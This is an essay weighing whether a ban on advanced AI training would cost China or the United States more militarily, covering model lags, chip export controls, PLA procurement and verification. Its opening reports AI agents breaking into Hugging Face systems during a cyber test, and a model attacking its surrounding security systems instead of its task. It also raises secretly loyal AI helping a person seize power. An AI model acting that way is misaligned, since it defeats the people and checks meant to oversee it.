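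Control is also a concern. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of cyber skills. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task in 56 per cent of the runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

The improvement is encouraging, but good behaviour in a test is limited evidence of how a much more capable system would behave in a war. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods, the first country to build one would gain no military advantage from it.

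Another risk is that the wrong people could control advanced AI. Fearon mentions work by Tom Davidson and others on AI that is secretly loyal to one person and could help them seize power. Xi has removed generals for disloyalty, and such an AI could be more dangerous to the party than any of those generals.

A ban would take away China's chance of reaching superintelligence first and keeping control of it, but it would also prevent the United States from doing so. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead. Removing even a small chance of being disarmed could matter a great deal to a government that fears for its survival. However, this benefit is large only if the five premises are reasonably plausible together, and the third looks doubtful for any country that takes protecting its nuclear forces seriously.

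The United States could benefit from developing advanced AI first without disarming China. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more about the outcome may accept a greater risk of nuclear war. Nuclear weapons protect the Chinese mainland well because any Chinese government would run enormous risks to defend it. They would be less useful for protecting an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait, where better American targeting and cyberattacks might stop a landing without threatening China's nuclear forces.

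## The gap between the United States and China in frontier AI and its military use

The chance that the United States would get more advanced AI first depends partly on how far ahead it is today. Its lead differs across AI models, the chips that train and run them, and the military use of both. On published tests, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months. China's chip industry is probably further behind. American forces also have much more experience using AI in war, though that lead is hard to express in months.

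### Chinese and American models

Epoch AI, an American research organization, compares the best open-weight models with the best models overall. In July 2026, the British institute AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one of those models more broadly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes a newer cyber estimate.

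| Source | Model tested | Subject of the tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model on each day | General index of many tests | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, programming, science, reasoning, mathematics | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

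Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the world's best model between January and late May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up even if it scores higher in only 5 per cent of statistical resamplings. If it must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

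Epoch measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, which is a reasonable stand-in for China's lag behind the United States. Chinese companies made the strongest open models of that period, and a closed Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.6.

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

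CAISI's eight-month figure is probably the most informative about general ability. V4 Pro appeared to be only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, but CAISI added others, some of them unpublished. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics contest, compared with 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44 compared with 78 on an unpublished programming test. Developers can tune a model for public tests, intentionally or not, and Epoch acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of six to eight months therefore seems more likely than four, and it would be longer if American companies had stronger models they hadn't released.

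In July 2026 a ranking of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, seemed to contradict these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a web page that users see. The ranking came from Arena, a company that asks people to choose the better of two answers. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2. Both results can be right because they measure different skills.

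None of these figures measures military power. A lag of several months in general ability is almost no guide to the quality of a missile's ship detector, because the detector is a small model trained on different data. The lag matters more for long, varied work such as planning. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times those of China's V4 Pro. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time, which is a large advantage if a plan has many steps.

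The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. AISI has a slower and a faster estimate of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete is growing. A model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long under the slower estimate and 2.8 times as long under the faster one. China could therefore stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in what its models can do.

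### Chips and export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, partly to keep them from the PLA. It has since loosened and tightened the rules. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms. Under a January 2026 rule, officials would judge each application separately, exports to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The American government would take 25 per cent.

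Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million AI chips, and the government approved nearly 880,000, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. By May it had approved 272,000 for four Chinese companies: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD. The Pentagon had already put Tencent on its list of companies it accuses of helping China's military, and it added the other three in June.

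Few of the approved chips reached the mainland. In mid-July an American official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026), partly because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

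By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese permission to enter, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipments without explanation, even though it had just sold $2.4 billion of such products to China in one quarter.

Ten thousand chips are enough to train a serious model. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft ban, 10,000 H200s would perform that many operations in about 76 days. Chinese companies also manage with less compute. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with under a tenth of GPT-5's compute, and about six months after GPT-5, it scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.

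A shortage of chips hampers the work around that one training run more than the run itself. Researchers test many ideas on smaller runs before they commit to a large one, and a company needs still more chips to serve its users. A laboratory with few chips can copy proven methods more easily than it can discover new ones.

Chinese companies have also rented chips that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries bought American chips and sold computing time on them to customers in China, which appeared to be legal. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule restricting this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company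 headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s.

The MIRI draft is far stricter than this export rule. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a training run on 750 H100s would exceed the draft's upper limit in about 15 days. The export rule only makes it hard for Chinese companies to rent enough chips for the largest models.

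China's domestic chip production is harder to judge. James describes homemade chips as having cornered the Chinese market. An Nvidia spokesperson said in June that China had enough for every military use, "with millions to spare". Nvidia had an interest in saying so, because there is less reason to forbid the sale of American chips if the PLA doesn't need them. MGR Online's *ฮือฮา! ส.สอเมริกันวิตกหลัง “ 7 มหาวิทยาลัยจีน” เชื่อมโยงกองทัพปักกิ่งต้องการชิปAI ของ Nvidia รุ่น H200 เชื่อเพื่อวิจัยอาวุธ*, a Thai summary of Bloomberg's reporting, cites experts who consider chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers still behind American ones in both quality and number. Both views could be correct, since China may have plenty of chips for its armed forces but too few to keep up with the American companies that train the largest models.

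### How civilian firms and universities supply the PLA

Procurement records show a steady military interest in American chips, mostly in small quantities. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that at least seven universities that support China's armed forces and defence industry were seeking access to H200s (carried by The Straits Times as *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*). Two of the universities, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group dedicated to aiding the PLA. Both wanted to rent the chips for their cybersecurity schools. Bloomberg found no violations of export controls and no sign that the universities wanted large numbers of chips, and it could not tell whether any of them had obtained access.

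At least one such purchase seems to have followed in October, when a US-blacklisted university with close PLA ties bought Nvidia H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

Older chips were already reaching these laboratories. The Standard's *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers* (2026) cites a Reuters review that found Beihang had bought a workstation with four Nvidia A100s and the Harbin Institute of Technology a system with eight. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the Harbin system is roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would let a laboratory keep six such systems in one place without declaring them.

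The sellers are often ordinary computer companies. Nvidia names more than 120 firms in China as partners. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of them had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations that the United States has blacklisted for military ties. Their customers included five of the Seven Sons, subsidiaries of three large defence contractors and a PLA unit. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000. Not every deal involved Nvidia products, and winning a bid doesn't prove that the goods were delivered.

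PLA units also ask for the chips directly. MGR Online summarises a New York Times report on 3,800 procurement records that the data company WireScreen compiled. In at least 500 cases, the units requested Nvidia chips, by name or by technical description. The requests came from almost every branch, including units that work on simulating nuclear explosions, cyberattacks and battle planning.

A few dozen GPUs are useful for much of what the PLA is trying to do. Two servers can run a large open-weight model for a headquarters, and one server can train many ship detectors. An Nvidia spokesperson called it "silly" to think that China's military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", which is a fair point about training frontier models. The chip shortage therefore probably hurts Moonshot and DeepSeek more than it hurts the PLA's own laboratories.

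The PLA depends on civilian companies less directly for software. A university or small contractor can tune a published DeepSeek or Moonshot model on military documents and sell the result to a PLA unit. The company that built the original model need not sign a contract with the PLA or even know about the sale, so procurement requests that specify DeepSeek models don't prove that DeepSeek works for the armed forces. This arrangement makes adoption cheap, but it leaves the unit dependent on a small supplier that may not understand the model well enough to fix it.

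### American forces and the campaign against Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The project led to the Maven Smart System, built largely by the software company Palantir. The system combines detections from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map and helps staff match targets to weapons. It resembles the order-dispatch process that PLA officers described in 2025, but by then American units had used their system for years.

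The best-known figure for its effect comes from a 2024 CSET study by Probasco, which reported that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The study compares the corps' performance in exercises with a real war. The figure is good evidence that software saves a lot of staff work, but it doesn't show how many of the targets would have been correct, or how well the system would work if an enemy cut its data links.

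American forces can also use closed frontier models. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their closed models are stronger than any open-weight model, but the companies have some say in how the Pentagon uses them. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out publicly because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Chinese suppliers who tune an open-weight model face no such conditions from its developer.

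InternetUA mentions a planning aid in the 2026 air campaign against Iran, which is consistent with software preparing options and officers approving the strikes. Software could help sort intelligence and assign aircraft and missiles faster without deciding on any attack.

The campaign gave American forces experience that the PLA lacks. After each strike, analysts could compare the software's recommendations with what the bombs hit, then correct the software or how they used it. PLA units can do this only with data from exercises.

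Still, Iran was a much easier opponent for such a system than China would be. It had far less ability to attack American satellites, networks and headquarters. Many targets in an air campaign are buildings and bases whose positions are known beforehand, whereas a war in the Taiwan Strait would involve hundreds of moving ships and launchers. Success against Iran also depended on aircraft, munitions and trained crews, so AI's contribution can't be judged from the outcome.

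The United States leads in wartime use of AI, but it may lose that lead more easily than its lead in models. Suppose an American company releases a model and a Chinese company matches it eight months later. If American forces take 24 months to approve their model, connect it to their systems and train staff, and the PLA takes 12, the PLA will be using its model 20 months after the American release, four months before American forces use theirs. These numbers are invented, and 12 months looks optimistic given the PLA's record of slow change. But the example shows that the lag between the two countries' laboratories may not match the lag between their militaries.

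### Routes for catching up, and a ban's effect on each

Open-weight models are the PLA's easiest route to advanced AI. Chinese companies keep releasing stronger ones, and anyone can adapt them. They are also cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at attacking a network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Epoch AI's list, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Such models would suit a mobile headquarters with little power and no reliable link to a data centre.

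Under the MIRI draft, the PLA would keep the open-weight models it had already downloaded but would get few new ones. Epoch estimates that even Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the training compute the draft allows.

China can now expect to reach today's American level in less than a year. If the ban stopped training in both countries and they kept their existing models, the American lead of several months would become a lasting gap between their best models. Better algorithms might let Chinese developers close some of that gap within the compute limit, though the draft's research rules are meant to prevent this.

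Distillation is a way to catch up by copying a stronger model's behaviour. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, including the worked reasoning if it can get it. Suppose a company collects 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens. At the $4.50 per million tokens that CAISI lists for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, the answers would cost $45,000. Answers from a stronger model at ten times the price would still cost only $450,000.

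A distilled model usually learns the skills shown in the answers it is trained on and misses others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an American accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models, and suggests that this may explain why K3 is strong in general but weak at writing exploits. If the original model refuses dangerous cyber requests, there are few answers on that subject to copy. This explanation is plausible, but K3 could have the same strengths and weaknesses if Moonshot had concentrated on coding and chat.

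A ban would end the steady supply of better teacher models, which is distillation's main attraction, but it might not stop Chinese developers from copying the American models that already existed. Tuning a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on those 10 billion tokens would stay below the draft's monitoring threshold. The draft's research restrictions might forbid the work, but inspectors would find it hard to detect on a small cluster. Distillation could therefore become China's best way to narrow the American lead under a ban.

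Chinese users can also misuse American services directly, for example by opening accounts through foreign companies or resellers. A military user could then ask a closed American model to write software or analyse a document without having to train its own. The American company can close the account if it notices. A careful officer would also hesitate to send secrets to a server in the United States, so American services are more useful for cyber research and programming than for planning an operation. Under a ban, these services would stop improving, but Chinese users could still misuse them.

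The draft would largely close the loophole of rented computing power, because it would put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under inspection, wherever it was. Stealing a model's weights would become more tempting, because a stolen model would stay among the best in the world instead of going out of date within months. A thief would get the finished American model without having to train it, and China already has enough chips to run copies.

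### Fast follower or lasting laggard

Some observers see China as a fast follower that can let American companies pay for the expensive discoveries. They can point to Kimi K3, the low running costs and the narrower cyber gap that AISI measured in 2026. A follower with better factories might even overtake the leader in war. If both sides have good enough recognition software, the side that can put it into a million drones has the advantage, even if the other side's best model is eight months newer.

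This reading is most convincing for drones and missiles, whose software is small and whose numbers depend on production, and less so for cyber operations and complex planning. Epoch's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month cyber lag does not show that the gap was still closing. The cheaper Chinese models also tended to stall in the longer simulated attacks, which require a model to keep going for many steps.

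The other reading is that China will stay behind because it lacks chips and combat experience. With fewer chips, a country can run fewer experiments and fewer copies of a model at once. If a headquarters can run only a tenth as many copies as its opponent, it can test only a tenth as many plans in an hour, even with an equally good model. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong complicate this argument, because Beijing chose to keep them out. Chinese leaders evidently thought protecting their own chip industry was worth some delay in AI, and they might decide differently if they expected a war.

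The PLA's lack of combat experience is harder to reverse by government order. The PLA could not learn how its officers respond when software is wrong during a missile attack by importing chips or downloading a better model. American officers have some of that experience, though none against an opponent as capable as China.

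## Whether China or the United States would lose more

A ban would deprive both armed forces of future gains, so its effect on the balance between them depends on which would have gained more. China could lose a great deal and still improve its relative position if the United States lost more. Nobody can measure either loss directly, because both depend on what officers would have done with AI that does not exist yet.

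### Relative cost as a sum

A simple formula for the relative cost to China is:

R = Σ wᵢ × (Cᵢ − Aᵢ)

Here i stands for a military function, such as cyber operations. Cᵢ is what the PLA would have gained from advanced AI in that function without a ban, and Aᵢ is what American forces would have gained. The weight wᵢ reflects how much the function matters in the war being considered, and the weights add up to 1. Under a ban, China forgoes its own gains but also avoids facing the American ones. A positive R means that China loses more, and a negative R means that the United States does.

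A gain counts only if the country's military would have used the AI. Even a very capable model would add nothing to A if the Pentagon never connected it to its command systems.

The table works through two cases with the same ban and the same weights. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Function | Weight | China's forgone gain | America's forgone gain | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
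| American forces use advanced AI better | Cyber | 0.4 | 6 | 10 | −1.6 |
| | Targeting and drones | 0.6 | 4 | 5 | −0.6 |
| | Total (R) | | | | −2.2 |
| The PLA uses it better in targeting and drones | Cyber | 0.4 | 7 | 8 | −0.4 |
| | Targeting and drones | 0.6 | 7 | 4 | +1.8 |
| | Total (R) | | | | +1.4 |

The United States gains more from AI in cyber in both cases. The country that would lose more from a ban differs between the cases mainly because the PLA uses AI much better for targeting and drones in one of them, which raises the gain it would give up there from 4 to 7.

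The weights can decide the sign of R only if each country would have gained more in one of the two functions. If American forces would have gained more in both, R is negative whatever the weights are. With the numbers in the lower half of the table, R is negative when cyber has a weight above 0.75. A long blockade would justify a higher cyber weight than a landing, because attacks on ports and shipping firms could do a lot of damage during a blockade. In a landing, finding and hitting ships is more urgent.

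The formula treats the functions as separate, although a cyberattack that shuts down an enemy's sensors also ruins its targeting. It also gives every point the same value, even though a defender who can already sink an invasion fleet gains little from more anti-ship capability.

### Helping the country that is behind

American companies lead in AI models by several months, and American forces have used the technology in war. Without a ban, the United States would probably get most new abilities first and might use them before China could counter them. On this argument, a ban helps China because the United States has more to lose.

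Scher and colleagues more or less accept this. They list as a drawback of their own agreement that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They work for an American institute and want governments to adopt the plan, so they had no reason to invent this drawback. But the concession is about technology, not military power, and "cedes" is a little too strong, because the United States would keep its better existing models while giving up the chance to extend and exploit its lead.

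How much a ban would help China depends on whether the ratio or the difference between the two countries' capabilities matters more. Suppose the best American model can handle tasks 2 units long, the best Chinese model can handle tasks 1 unit long, and both lengths double every eight months without a ban. After two years they would be 16 and 8, whereas a ban would keep them at 2 and 1. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the difference is 8 units without a ban and 1 unit with one. In cyber operations the difference may matter more, because a defence that stops a two-step attack may be useless against one with sixteen steps.

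Some scholars doubt that the American lead is worth much. In a chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. They also expect governments to be so unsure of how large any lead is, and how long it will last, that they would hesitate to exploit it. If they are right, then without a ban the United States would gain only slightly more than China wherever their forces are equally good at using AI, and a ban would bring China little relief.

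A country that is behind in building models may also not be behind in using them. Mueller considers the possibility that Beijing expects China to be better than the United States at using artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). China would then have more reason to steal the results of American research than to attack the laboratories. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use AGI developed by a private American laboratory. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives that doubt some support.

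The evidence that the PLA would use advanced AI better than the US military is mixed. It is fairly strong for drones, where factories matter as much as software. It is weak for planning and command, because the PLA has been slow to change its doctrine and Xi has little trust in his generals. The argument that a freeze helps China therefore seems strongest in cyber operations and campaign planning.

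China might also gain from a ban because it could buy more American chips. The MIRI draft would give AI chip sales between member countries a presumption of approval, whereas the United States now restricts such sales to China. More chips would let a Chinese headquarters run more copies of the models it already had. However, the technical body would have to approve each transfer, and the United States could veto the body's decisions, so China could not count on the supply.

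### Permanent inferiority

The ban would also turn a temporary Chinese disadvantage into a lasting one. Suppose that coordinating a month-long campaign requires a model that can handle tasks of 2 units, and that only the United States has one when the ban begins. China would otherwise have gotten such a model eight months later, but under the ban it might never get one. American forces could keep using theirs, so in this case only China would lose.

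The ban would therefore hurt China most in abilities that the United States had just acquired. It would help China in abilities that neither side had yet but that the United States would have acquired first or used better. "Never" may be too strong, since Chinese developers could narrow the gap by tuning and distilling existing models.

A freeze would frustrate the PLA theorists who hope to leap a generation ahead. How much that hope is worth depends on how likely it is to succeed. Take the two invented values of R from the table. If Chinese leaders saw a 30 per cent chance that the PLA would turn out to be the better user, the expected relative cost would be:

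0.3 × 1.4 + 0.7 × (−2.2) = −1.12

Chinese leaders would still expect the United States to lose more from the ban. Their confidence in the PLA would have to exceed about 61 per cent before they expected China to lose more. Leaders who particularly feared the worst outcome would want even more confidence, because the ban would keep China from falling far behind as well as from pulling far ahead.

China's risk of permanent inferiority is greatest in chipmaking. MIRI notes that American companies design most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and that the most advanced machines for printing circuits come only from the Dutch company ASML. China is trying to reproduce each step, but progress is slow. The draft ban would restrict advances in making AI chips, but its text leaves unclear whether a Chinese factory could copy a process that TSMC already uses.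 Every member of the Executive Council would have to agree to transfers of chipmaking equipment, so the United States could keep blocking them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. Under a long ban, the PLA would have to keep replacing the chips in its headquarters, either with slower Chinese ones or with foreign ones that might stop arriving in a war. It could make up for slow chips by using more of them, but that would require more electricity and larger buildings. These constraints would make large models somewhat harder to run but would hardly affect the small models in missiles and drones.

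### Competition in ships, missiles and drones

If neither country could train better general-purpose models, each would look for advantages elsewhere. China builds more ships than any other country and dominates the market for small drones, while the United States is short of missiles. A ban that shifted the competition towards industrial production would seem to favor China.

Which country would lose more from a ban depends on whether advanced AI adds to industrial strength or makes up for the lack of it. If China had 300 drones and the United States had 100, software that made each drone 50 percent more effective would give China the equivalent of 150 more drones and the United States only 50, so China would lose more from a ban. But if AI instead helped factories, and let the United States double its output from 100 missiles to 200 while raising China's only from 300 to 350, the United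 States would lose more.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make converting civilian equipment to military use much faster, because most of the change would be in software. For example, a cargo ship that navigates by itself could receive missile launchers and become an uncrewed warship. This could add to China's industrial strength, since a country with many cargo ships and civilian drones would have more to convert. But much of this conversion could use narrow AI, which a ban would leave available, so the additional loss to China may be small.

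Advanced AI would probably be slow to increase American factory output, because even a cheaper missile design needs a production line. A ban of a few years might therefore prevent very little American production, but a ban of several decades could prevent a lot and would protect China's industrial advantage much better.

The United States could also respond by spending more on shipyards and ammunition. A ban would free engineers and electricity for other work, but not necessarily money, because investors who put billions into AI companies in the hope of large profits have no particular reason to invest in shipyards. China's government has more control over where its companies invest, so it could probably redirect its industry faster.

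### What inspectors would learn

Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, in which governments cannot verify a limit without exposing secrets that matter more to them than the limit does. Nuclear inspections avoided this problem because a visit to a power reactor revealed little about a country's conventional forces. Civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors might have to examine the algorithms, the training data and how the armed forces used them. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the security risks of such openness "inevitably outweigh" the benefits of restraint.

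Inspections would not inevitably expose military secrets. Inspectors can count chips and measure the cables between them without reading any files, and the MIRI draft relies heavily on checks of this kind. The risk of exposure is much greater for the medium-sized training runs that inspectors would have to approve. The technical body could demand copies of a model during and after training, so a PLA model for interpreting satellite images could end up with a body that reports to Washington.

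Equally long inspections would probably reveal more about the PLA than about American forces. The United States already publishes detailed budgets, and Congress and journalists expose many of its failures. Foreign analysts of the PLA work largely from journal articles and procurement notices. If inspectors learned that a well-known Chinese command system barely worked, the PLA would lose some of its power to deter.

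The draft would also give each government a list, updated every 90 days, of the other's large AI clusters, with their locations and the types and numbers of chips. Governments would have to gather the chips into few enough places for inspectors to monitor. Scher and colleagues suggest that each site be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with international flights, which would make it harder to keep a military cluster at a remote base.

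In a war over Taiwan, either side could use such a list to choose targets, but it would help the United States more. American bombers and submarines could attack sites in China with conventional weapons. Most of China's conventional missiles fall well short of the American mainland, so China would have to rely on cyberattacks or sabotage.

The United States would also bear part of the burden. It has more large AI clusters than China, and its companies would have Chinese inspectors in the buildings that hold the world's best models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that countries might see the lighter checks at sensitive sites as unfair.

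The formula can include the burden of inspections as an extra term. If that burden were 3 points for China and 1 for the United States, again with invented numbers, R would rise by 2. A relative cost of −2.2 would become −0.2, and the ban would hardly favour either side.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI rather than limit AI itself. It could, for example, require distinct hardware or safety protocols. This separation would avoid some inspections but create another problem for the PLA, which gets much of its AI by adapting civilian models and buying from ordinary computer companies.

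### A hidden American programme

Beijing's worst outcome would be to stop its own work while the United States secretly continued. Let p be the chance of this and D the extra relative loss that China would suffer if it happened. The expected relative cost becomes:

R + p × D

If R = −2.2 and D = 10, a ban that everyone obeyed would favour China by 2.2 points, but a ban with a hidden American programme would disadvantage it by 7.8. The expected effect is zero when the chance of cheating, p, is 2.2 ÷ 10 = 0.22. If p is higher, the ban would disadvantage China on average.

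That threshold depends heavily on D. If D were 20 points, an 11 per cent chance of cheating would be enough for China to reject the ban, but if D were 5 points, China could tolerate a chance of 44 per cent. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would let the United States disarm China will put D very high and reject the ban even if cheating is unlikely. If nuclear weapons would still protect the Chinese mainland, D is smaller, though it could include the loss of any chance of taking Taiwan by force.

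The chance of cheating depends largely on how well governments can find hidden data centres. The table shows the judgements of Scher and colleagues and how long a cluster of each size would take to repeat GPT-5's training. These times use the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume and Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-5's training compute.

| Hidden H100s | How hard to find | Time to repeat GPT-5's training |
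|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 8 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 76 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 2.1 years |
| 100 or fewer | Possibly quite difficult | 21 years or more |

The clusters that are easiest to hide are thus the least useful. A secret programme would also have to go well beyond GPT-5 to give the United States an advantage, since better models already exist. But the programme could improve its algorithms. Past progress cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a secret team could do the 1,000-chip run in about three months, though a small team working alone would probably make slower progress.

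Other factors would make it hard for the United States to keep such a programme secret. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this kind of research, and the draft provides for interviews and whistleblower rewards. American employees could also go to journalists or members of Congress. A Chinese researcher who exposed a secret PLA project would risk much more, so the United States might have more reason than China to fear cheating.

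Beijing may not find this reassuring. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, which is why they reject a system based on voluntary declarations. The United States has far more AI chips to divert, and its intelligence agencies have long experience of running secret programmes. China's decision depends on its leaders' own estimate of the risk, and they are unlikely to trust an American one.

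If China found a hidden programme in time, it could limit the damage. It would still have its own chips and researchers, and MIRI expects that a country in this position would try sabotage, or abandon the agreement and resume training. D is therefore much smaller if China discovers the programme after three months rather than three years. But keeping chips would also let the United States break out quickly, which shortens the warning time for both sides.

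Mueller mentions that the United States could also reassure Beijing by deliberately leaving its AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack. Gathering American chips into a few declared sites would partly achieve this. But it would reassure China only if China could disable those sites, and most of them would be out of range of its conventional missiles.

### Start date, length and limits on inference

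A ban's start date could change the sign of R. If the ban began late in 2027 rather than early, China might have a model that matched GPT-6 Astra at hacking, though American companies would probably have something newer by then. China would do best if the ban began soon after it caught up in an important ability and before the United States acquired the next one. Negotiators could hardly arrange this, because neither side would know exactly what the other had in its laboratories.

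Starting the ban much later would be worse in some ways for both countries. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret government data centres existed in 2025, but they warn that governments may build some as they come to appreciate what superintelligence could do for them. More hidden chips would raise p, and more capable models would require more intrusive inspections. Both changes would make China less willing to join, although American forces would face the same problems.

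A short ban might favour China more than a long one. Suppose American forces would have gained 2 points a year from advanced AI. Suppose the PLA would have gained 1 point a year for the first five years, because it adopts new methods slowly, and 3 points a year after that, once its factories and reformed staffs could make full use of the technology. After five years of the ban, China would have forgone 5 points and the United States 10, so R would be −5. After ten years both would have forgone 20. After 15 years China would have forgone 35 and the United States 30, so R would be +5.

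These numbers depend on the PLA eventually becoming the better user of advanced AI. If American forces kept their advantage, the ban would favour China more each year it lasted. Someone who expects China's industry to prevail eventually has more reason to worry about the length of the ban than someone who thinks the PLA will always lag.

Fear of cheating would also grow with time. If the chance that the United States started a successful hidden programme were 3 per cent each year, the cumulative chance would pass 22 per cent in the ninth year. Kreps argues that prolonged uncertainty about a rival's progress is itself a major danger. A ban lasting decades would extend that uncertainty unless inspections worked well.

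Which country would lose more also depends on how the ban ends. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risks substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. If it expired or collapsed after five years, the United States would probably restart faster, because it would still have more chips and more people who had trained the largest models. Chinese planners would have to weigh that disadvantage against whatever they had gained during the ban. The draft would let the Council cap chip production to prevent stockpiling, which would slow a restart but wouldn't affect the chips each side already had.

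Limits on inference would affect the two countries differently. Suppose American headquarters could run 10,000 copies of a planning model and Chinese headquarters 1,000. A cap of 1,000 copies each would cut American capacity by nine-tenths and leave China's unchanged. A speed limit on military clusters could therefore be quite attractive to Beijing, much more so than a rule that let inspectors read officers' questions to the models. The effect on R thus depends more on how governments enforced the limits than on whether they had any.

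### What Beijing has agreed to limit

China's official statements give some indication of how much it values military AI. In a 2021 position paper on regulating military uses of AI, China warned of strategic miscalculation, escalation and damage to the global strategic balance. In 2024 it agreed with the United States on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026).

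China probably gave up very little by making the nuclear statement. The party insists on absolute control of its forces and would be very unlikely to let software launch a nuclear weapon. The statement also leaves the PLA free to use AI to provide early warning, choose conventional targets and advise commanders in a nuclear crisis. It is good evidence that Beijing sees little value in automated nuclear launch, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much Beijing values AI in the rest of the kill chain.

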